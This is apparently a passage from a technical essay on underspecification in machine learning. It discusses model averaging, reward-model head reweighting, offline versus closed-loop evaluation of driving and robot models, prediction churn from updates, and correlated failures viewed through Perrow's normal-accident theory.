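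On Camelyon17, the best of 12 models reached 82.5% accuracy at the test hospital, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training. That is below the DivDis result, but Teney and colleagues retrained only a final classifier on a frozen network, and they found that the result depended heavily on which network they froze. They also used the test labels to choose the best model. The method can therefore produce a model this accurate, but an engineer would still need a way to identify it without those labels.

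### Reweighting the heads

Hypothesis reweighting, which Lee, Williams and colleagues developed for reward models, keeps all the heads and changes how much each one counts. If head k makes Lₖ errors on a few labelled examples from the intended use, its weight is:

wₖ = exp(−Lₖ) / Σ exp(−Lⱼ)

Each additional error divides a head's weight by about 2.7 relative to the others, so a head with three more errors than the best one has about 5% of the best one's weight. With 100 small heads on a reward model of two billion parameters, the method adds less than 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

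On the benchmark RewardBench, the original two-billion-weight model scored 88.4%, and an equal average of the 100 heads scored 87.1%. Reweighting the heads with one labelled example from each of the benchmark's component datasets lowered the score to 86.5%, while five examples per dataset raised it to 88.5% and ten raised it to 89.7%. For this model, one example per dataset is evidently too few to rely on, and five only return the score to about the original model's level. An eight-billion-weight model improved from 94.0% to 95.0% with ten examples per dataset.

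The method did no better than an equal average on four datasets from the WILDS benchmark, which contain shifts such as new cameras and regions. Lee, Williams and colleagues suggest that none of the heads had learned what was needed for the new conditions. The heads of a reward model may already represent the ways people's preferences differ, but nothing in ordinary training makes a head suited to images from a camera absent from the training data.

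### The case for and against averaging

Averaging the predictions of models from several training runs needs no new data or labels, only more computation. It reliably helps on familiar inputs, because every near-optimal model is mostly right and their differing errors partly cancel. D'Amour and colleagues doubt that it also helps on shifted inputs. Some near-optimal models behave badly on those inputs, and an average includes them.

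Researchers compared averages of up to 50 ResNet-50 classifiers with the best single classifier. On ordinary ImageNet images, averaging a few models was enough to beat the best one. Doing so on the stress tests required averaging more models, especially where the models differed more. On pixelated images, even the average of all 50 did worse than the best single model.

This comparison favours selection because D'Amour and colleagues identified the best model from its score on the test. An engineer with no pixelated images could not have identified that model and would have had to choose between averaging and an arbitrary run. Averaging often does well against an arbitrary run. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that averaging independently trained networks gave the best accuracy and calibration of four methods, both on CIFAR-10 and on a heavily corrupted version. BatchEnsemble,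 which saves computing resources by having the members share most of their weights, did worse.

Averaging several models' predictions can give higher accuracy than the best single model. In the experiment by Rubinstein and colleagues, the average of the models trained with their method scored 43.0% on ImageNet-A, while the best individual models from any method scored about 38.5%. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* explains how this can happen. If models rely on many different misleading cues, averaging weakens the effect of each cue. Suppose one model gives a photograph of a cat a 50% chance of being a dog, 40% a cat and 10% a fox, and another gives 10%, 40% and 50%. Both are wrong, but their average puts "cat" first, with 40% against 30% for each of the others. An average can correct an error that every model makes only if there are at least three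 possible answers, because on a yes-or-no task all the models would be wrong in the same direction.

Whether to average therefore depends on how many runs follow the right rule. If most do and a few follow a shortcut, the average will usually follow the right rule. If only one run in five does, the average will usually follow the shortcut, and the engineer would do better to find the one good run. Averaging also leaves in place any errors the runs share, as it did with the reward-model ensembles.

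Averaging does not necessarily help more when models disagree more. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) examined majority votes among three language models on three benchmarks. Groups that disagreed more gained less from voting, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.69. Much of this pattern is due to differences in ability, since weak models are often wrong and therefore often disagree.

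### Constraints and held-out accuracy

D'Amour and colleagues note that an engineer can combine the two approaches by averaging only models that meet the application's requirements. A constraint builds a requirement into training, which makes the pipeline more likely to return models that meet it. The constraint has to be specific to the task and relies on information from someone who knows the task. D'Amour and colleagues suggest causal diagrams and explanations of individual predictions as possible ways to express a constraint.

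They also claim that when the problem is underspecification, a constraint need not reduce held-out accuracy. This follows almost directly from the definition. If the near-optimal set contains a model that meets the requirement, choosing that model lowers accuracy by at most the small tolerance that defines the set. Whether the set contains such a model and whether training can find it must be tested.

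The choice among models can sometimes be narrowed with little or no loss of accuracy. Removing the time stamp from the kidney model and training BERT models on swapped pronouns both left held-out accuracy nearly unchanged. D'Amour and colleagues cite similar work by Webster and colleagues, who reduced gendered correlations in BERT models with little or no loss of accuracy. The penalty that Teney and colleagues use to keep models sensitive to natural variation typically had no effect on ordinary accuracy.

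Experiments that compare training with and without a constraint can show that any loss of accuracy is small, but not that it is zero. If held-out accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.1 points across seeds, ten runs with the constraint and ten without can detect a difference of about 0.09 points. A smaller loss would go unnoticed, though it would rarely matter.

The claim does not cover structural failures, such as the skin-lesion classifier's reliance on surgical ink. A constraint can also require something that no accurate model can do. Rubinstein and colleagues trained their models to give different predictions for the same labelled training images, and accuracy collapsed under the strongest settings.

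If held-out accuracy falls, the failure may be structural, or the constraint may just have made training harder. Unchanged accuracy is more informative, because if the constrained model also passes the stress test, the engineer has found a model in the near-optimal set that behaves as required. The stress test is still needed because the constraint might have removed only one route to the shortcut, as removing the kidney model's time stamp may have done.

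## Predicting how a learned component will behave in a larger system

Engineers can build large systems because they do not have to understand every part at once. Each part comes with a contract, a statement of what it will do for any input that meets certain conditions. For example, a sorting routine's contract may state that it will put any list of numbers in ascending order. An engineer can rely on that contract when connecting the routine to other parts, and can later replace the routine with any other that meets the same contract. Where a failure would be serious, the engineer may also install several versions and count on them not to fail together.

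In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) argue that learned models rarely behave like such parts because they have no explicit specification, and cite the 2020 underspecification preprint on this point. One reason for the missing specification, given earlier by Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, is that engineers need machine learning exactly when they cannot express the behaviour they want as program logic without relying on data.

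### Held-out accuracy as a contract

Validation does provide a kind of contract, but it concerns an average over one distribution. How much of it survives inside a larger system depends on how the system changes the mix of inputs. Let e(x) be the probability that the model is wrong about input x, and let p(x) and q(x) be the share of inputs equal to x in validation and in use. If no input is more than c times as common in use as in validation, then:

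error rate in use = Σ q(x)e(x) ≤ c Σ p(x)e(x) = c × held-out error rate

If no input is more than five times as common in use as in validation, a model with a 1% held-out error rate will err on at most 5% of inputs in use. Held-out error gives no such bound for inputs that validation never included.

The sorting routine's contract holds wherever the engineer puts the routine, but the learned component's contract from validation depends on q, which the rest of the system determines. Tests of the component alone therefore cannot show how much of its contract still holds in the system. This follows from the definitions, but experiments are needed to find out how often it causes trouble, and researchers on self-driving cars have run many of them.

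### Driving models with similar prediction errors

A driving model's steering affects the images its camera records next, much as a network in a climate simulation affects its own later inputs. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models to predict an expert's steering angle from camera images, varying the data, the architecture and the training method. They measured each model's prediction error on recorded drives, then had each model drive 25 routes in the CARLA simulator.

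When the recordings came from a forward-facing camera, the absolute correlation between squared prediction error and success rate was only 0.39. It rose to 0.54 when the recorded driver's steering included random disturbances, and to 0.77 when footage from two side cameras was also added. These recordings include views away from the expert's path, which a model will see after making a small mistake. All three correlations cover only the half of the models with the lowest prediction errors, and this narrow range probably weakened them.

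In a town that the training data did not include, two driving models had the same squared error, 0.0066, but one completed 1 of 25 routes and the other completed 14. In another pair with similar errors, one model crashed on every route, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A brief mistake in a turn hardly affects the average error but can end a drive. These results show that models with equal prediction error can drive very differently, but they do not show that the random seed alone can cause the difference, because the models in each pair had different training methods.

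A later study, *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, 2019), compared two models that differed only in their random seed, in dense traffic in an unfamiliar town. One hit other vehicles more often. The other completed more routes but ran out of time more often, because it tended to stop when there was no danger. An engineer who added an emergency brake after watching the first model would have done little to fix the second model's main weakness, its unnecessary stops.

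The same study trained 12 copies with different seeds and reports the "variance" of their success rate as 42% in dense traffic and 23% on empty streets. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet reduced these figures to 38% and 4%. The units are unclear, since a success rate between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 25%. A variance of 42 squared percentage points would mean a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, but the text describes the success rate as changing by up to 42%. On either reading, pretraining made the copies' success rates much more similar on empty streets but only slightly more similar in dense traffic.

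### A robot arm that sometimes did not start

Cowling (2026) tested this more directly on a physical robot in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*. The task was to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. Cowling fine-tuned four copies of SmolVLA, a pretrained model that turns camera images and instructions into movements, on 200 human demonstrations, using a different random seed for each copy. The copies' errors on 25 further demonstrations differed by about 1%. In ten attempts each on the robot, the four copies moved the arm from its resting position 2, 3, 6 and 10 times.

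If all four copies had the same chance of starting, a spread this wide would occur well under 1% of the time. The evidence that the seeds' success rates differ is weaker across all five training set sizes that Cowling tried (p = 0.04). The study also covers only one task in one laboratory, in dimmer light than in the demonstrations.

Held-out demonstrations could not reveal this fault, because the human operator always moved the arm. The closest case was the idle moment at the start of a recording, when the correct prediction is to stay still. Removing those moments from the training data of another model, Diffusion Policy, raised its success from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70, although its held-out error looked slightly worse. Two other models trained on the untrimmed demonstrations never failed to start, so the data did not cause the fault in every model.

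Average error can be misleading even when the arm does move. *RACE* (2026), which proposes a different offline score for robot models, points out that a robot can correct some deviations from the demonstrated movement but not others. Training that reduces only the correctable deviations will lower the validation error without making the robot succeed more often.

### When offline tests do predict online results

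*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a technical report from Waymo, gives more encouraging results. As the researchers used more computation to train larger models of one design, failures in simulated driving fell steadily. Offline error fell too, and the report concludes that offline error can be a good proxy for online performance. However, the researchers had first used online tests to adjust how assertively each model drove, so the comparison did not rely on offline information alone.

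A better offline test also helps predict how a component will behave in use. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published scores for different driving systems. Among seven systems, the average distance between the predicted and recorded paths predicted simulator performance poorly. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, though the scores they list give −0.14, and neither differs reliably from zero. Among eight systems, a newer offline score that accounts for collisions, leaving the road and slow progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with simulator scores. The main exception, SafeDrive, came third offline and fifth in the simulator. It avoided collisions best, but the simulator penalises overcautious driving more heavily than the offline score does.

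*DriveE2E* (2025) found similarly mixed results among five driving systems. The system with the largest offline error also drove worst, but the one with the smallest error did not drive best.

These results fit the pattern Miller and colleagues found for image classifiers, where held-out accuracy was good for ranking widely different models but little help with small differences. Cowling's data show both effects in one experiment. Across versions of a model called ACT trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations, held-out error had a rank correlation of −0.88 with success on the robot. Among copies trained on the same demonstrations, the correlation was +0.28, which could easily be due to chance. But each copy made only ten attempts, so the test could have missed a modest relationship.

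### Replacing one model with another

Because the contract from validation concerns an average, a new model can meet it better than the old one and still be wrong where the old one was right. Suppose that on a yes-or-no task an update corrects a share g of the answers and spoils a share b:

change in accuracy = g − b

share of answers that change = g + b

If an update raises a model's accuracy by one percentage point and changes 8% of its answers, 4.5% of the answers have gone from wrong to right and 3.5% from right to wrong. Researchers call the share of changed answers "churn" and the newly wrong answers "negative flips". *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) calculates that replacing a 90% accurate model with a 91% accurate one could change from 1% to 19% of predictions.

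Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, measured how much a network's predictions change when it is simply retrained. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 five times. Accuracy was close to 91.7% each time, but any two runs disagreed on 8.0% of the test images on average. Using the same starting weights reduced the disagreement to 5.7%. Also fixing the order of the examples eliminated it on ordinary processors, but left 3.7% on graphics processors, because their calculations are not exactly repeatable.

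Updates to language models usually change much more than the seed. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examined five updates within families of open models with seven to nine billion weights. Every model's output was generated by taking the most probable token at each step, so the differences did not come from random sampling. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, each new version failed 10 to 17 problems that the old one had solved. On a general knowledge question about the loudest animal, one version of Qwen correctly answered the blue whale, but its successor answered the howler monkey.

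These counts show what an operator faces when replacing a language model with its successor, but they do not measure underspecification, because the developers also changed the data and training methods. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs of the spoiled answers, such as low confidence or a large difference between the two versions' probabilities. No sign worked best for every task and update. They also built a prototype that sends risky questions back to the old model.

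A changed answer matters more when another program acts on it. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that newly wrong answers can disrupt later processing even when average performance improves. Corrections can also cause errors. Sculley and colleagues describe a model that has learned to compensate for another model's badly calibrated output. If the other model's owners fix its calibration without telling anyone, the first model will keep compensating for a problem that no longer exists, which makes its own output wrong.

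### Self-defeating improvements

One remedy is to retrain every model that depends on the changed one, but Wu and colleagues found that this is not always enough. They define a self-defeating improvement as an update that improves one model on its own test but worsens another model that uses its output, even after the second model is retrained.

Their example is a vision system that a self-driving car might use. One network compares the images from two cameras and estimates the disparity of each point, meaning how far it shifts between the images. Nearby points shift more than distant ones, so the system can convert disparity d into depth z and build a three-dimensional picture. Two further networks use that picture to find cars and pedestrians. The conversion is:

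z = C/d, so error in z ≈ (z²/C) × error in d

C is a constant that depends on the cameras. The same error in disparity causes four times as large an error in depth at 40 metres as at 20.

Wu and colleagues first trained the disparity network to minimise depth error, then trained a new version to minimise disparity error. The average disparity error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. They retrained two detector designs on the output of each version. The table gives the detectors' average precision in three dimensions, where higher is better.

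| Detector | Old disparity network | New disparity network |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |

The new disparity network was more accurate within 20 metres and less accurate beyond. Most cars are farther away than that, so the car detectors received less accurate information about them. The pedestrian test counted only people within 20 metres, where the information had improved, yet one detector still did much worse. Wu and colleagues suspected that blurred distant pedestrians in the training data had made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they trained that detector only on people within 20 metres, the new network raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20.

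When one model feeds another, a breakdown of the system's error has separate terms for two problems. The first model can discard information that the second one needs, and the second can fail to use better information because its design is too simple or it has too few training examples.

The differences for cars are about one point, and Wu and colleagues do not report the spread across seeds, so retraining alone might produce differences of this size. The drop of almost seven points for pedestrians is harder to dismiss, and its reversal with different training data supports the explanation. The upgrade changed the loss function rather than the seed. A new seed could cause similar trouble if it moved errors from near points to far ones without changing the average disparity error, but the study did not test this.

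### Whether redundant copies fail independently

Aircraft and power stations often have backup parts that do the same job. If each of two parts fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, they fail together only 0.01% of the time. Two copies of a network trained with different seeds may not give the same protection, because their failures may not be independent.

Let ε(x) be the share of runs that get input x wrong, as in Jordan's analysis of image classifiers. For any one input, two copies with separately chosen seeds are both wrong with probability ε(x)². Averaged over all inputs:

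chance that both are wrong = average of ε(x)² = (average of ε(x))² + variance of ε(x)

If the copies failed independently, the risk would be only the first term. The variance is the extra risk from inputs that are hard for nearly every copy.

Jordan's figures for CIFAR-10 are enough to calculate this risk. The average error rate was 5.58%, so if two copies erred independently, both would be wrong on 0.3% of images. Jordan's formula predicts a spread in test scores of 0.145 points on 10,000 images, which implies that two copies were both wrong on about 3.5%. When one copy misclassified an image, the other did too about 60% of the time. In the results of Bhojanapalli and colleagues, two networks that each err on 8.3% of images disagree on only 8.0%, so both must be wrong on at least 4.4%, about six times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

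A second copy therefore adds much less protection than it would if failures were independent, at least on familiar data. On unfamiliar inputs, extra copies are useless if every accurate model makes the same mistake, in which case ε(x) is 1. If half of all runs make the mistake, two copies will disagree half the time on a yes-or-no task, and the system can then stop or ask a person. Underspecification is in this respect easier to guard against than a structural failure, because disagreement between copies can reveal it.

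Agreement between copies is less informative than disagreement. If half of all training runs produce a model that makes a particular mistake on a yes-or-no task, two copies from separate runs will both make it, and so agree, a quarter of the time. Copies can also share a fault that the data did not require, as the 100 BERT models did on passive sentences and the ensembles of reward models did on lists.

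Combining models trained with different seeds does not reliably prevent predictions from changing when a model is replaced. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) studied how predictions change when researchers train on a different sample of the data. Combining models trained on different resamples reduced these changes on every test split, but combining models trained with different seeds did not reduce them consistently.

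Redundancy also makes improvements riskier. Sculley and colleagues point out that making one member of an ensemble more accurate can make the ensemble less accurate if that member's remaining mistakes overlap more with those of the others. Wu and colleagues constructed an example in which a third model got every answer right by using the complementary mistakes of two classifiers. When they replaced one classifier with a perfect version, the third model lost information it had relied on and began to make mistakes.

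### Interactive complexity

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), published after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow studied accidents that arise from the way parts interact. He used the term interactive complexity for systems whose parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot readily foresee or understand. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable when such a system is also tightly coupled. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes tight coupling as a lack of slack, where one event directly causes the next and people have little time or opportunity to step in.

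Researchers have since applied the theory to AI. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that giving AI components a broader role makes a system harder to understand and so makes such accidents more common. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who stresses that accidents can happen even when no component has failed. Todd LaPorte and others challenged Perrow's pessimism by studying organisations that run hazardous technology without serious accidents, as Dietterich (2018) describes in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*.

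Sculley and colleagues describe a related principle in software, which they call CACE, or "Changing Anything Changes Everything." A learned model mixes its inputs, so a change to one input, setting or sampling method can alter how it uses all the others. They also warn of "hidden tight coupling" when other programs use a model's output without the model owners' knowledge. They anticipate part of the underspecification argument by warning that a training method may rely on the wrong one of two correlated inputs. Sculley later co-authored the 2020 preprint.

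No author appears to have connected underspecification with Perrow's theory, so any claim that it adds to interactive complexity is an inference. Measurements show that copies of a model with nearly equal validation scores can behave differently online. If a system has five learned components and retraining can give each of them one of two behaviours in some untested situation, there are 32 possible systems with the same component scores. Operators who have learned how one of these systems behaves could be surprised by another with the same documentation.

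Conventional software also has behaviour that its specification leaves open. The C programming language does not fix the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments, so two correct compilers can produce programs that behave differently. Ordinary code can also cause the kind of accident that Perrow described. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of unexpected behaviour from obsolete code. A C programmer can look up what the language leaves open and avoid depending on it, but nobody can list what a neural network's training data leaves open, because nobody knows all the rules that would fit the data.

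A stronger objection is that operators run one particular checkpoint, not the whole set of near-optimal models. Once its weights are fixed, engineers can test that checkpoint inside the system where it will work. If 1,000 independent test drives produce no failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate under those conditions is below about 0.3%. If the system never changes, underspecification adds little to the ordinary difficulty of testing it.

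However, that evidence applies only to the checkpoint that the engineers tested. Retraining gives them a new component that has had no test drives, and the results from the four copies of SmolVLA show that the old record may be a poor guide to how it will behave. The old tests are still a useful list of things to check, but the engineers have to run them again. A company that updates its models every few weeks may never accumulate 1,000 drives with the same version.

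Testing a component inside the larger system also covers only the conditions that the engineers tried, and even those may not repeat exactly. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) reports five runs of the same driving model on the same simulated route, which produced two outcomes, with scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision, after which the simulator's physics diverged. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), Cowling tested robot-arm checkpoints twice on the same ten ball positions. In 40 of the 120 pairs of attempts, one attempt succeeded and the other failed. Fixing the model's weights removes one source of uncertainty, but the rest of the system can still vary.

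Underspecification seems to add to interactive complexity mainly when engineers retrain or replace a component. It makes the effects of existing connections between the parts harder to predict from component tests, but does not create new connections. How much harm follows depends on how tightly the system is coupled. When the robot arm failed to start, it stayed at rest and Cowling could try again, but a car that brakes too late may leave nobody time to respond.
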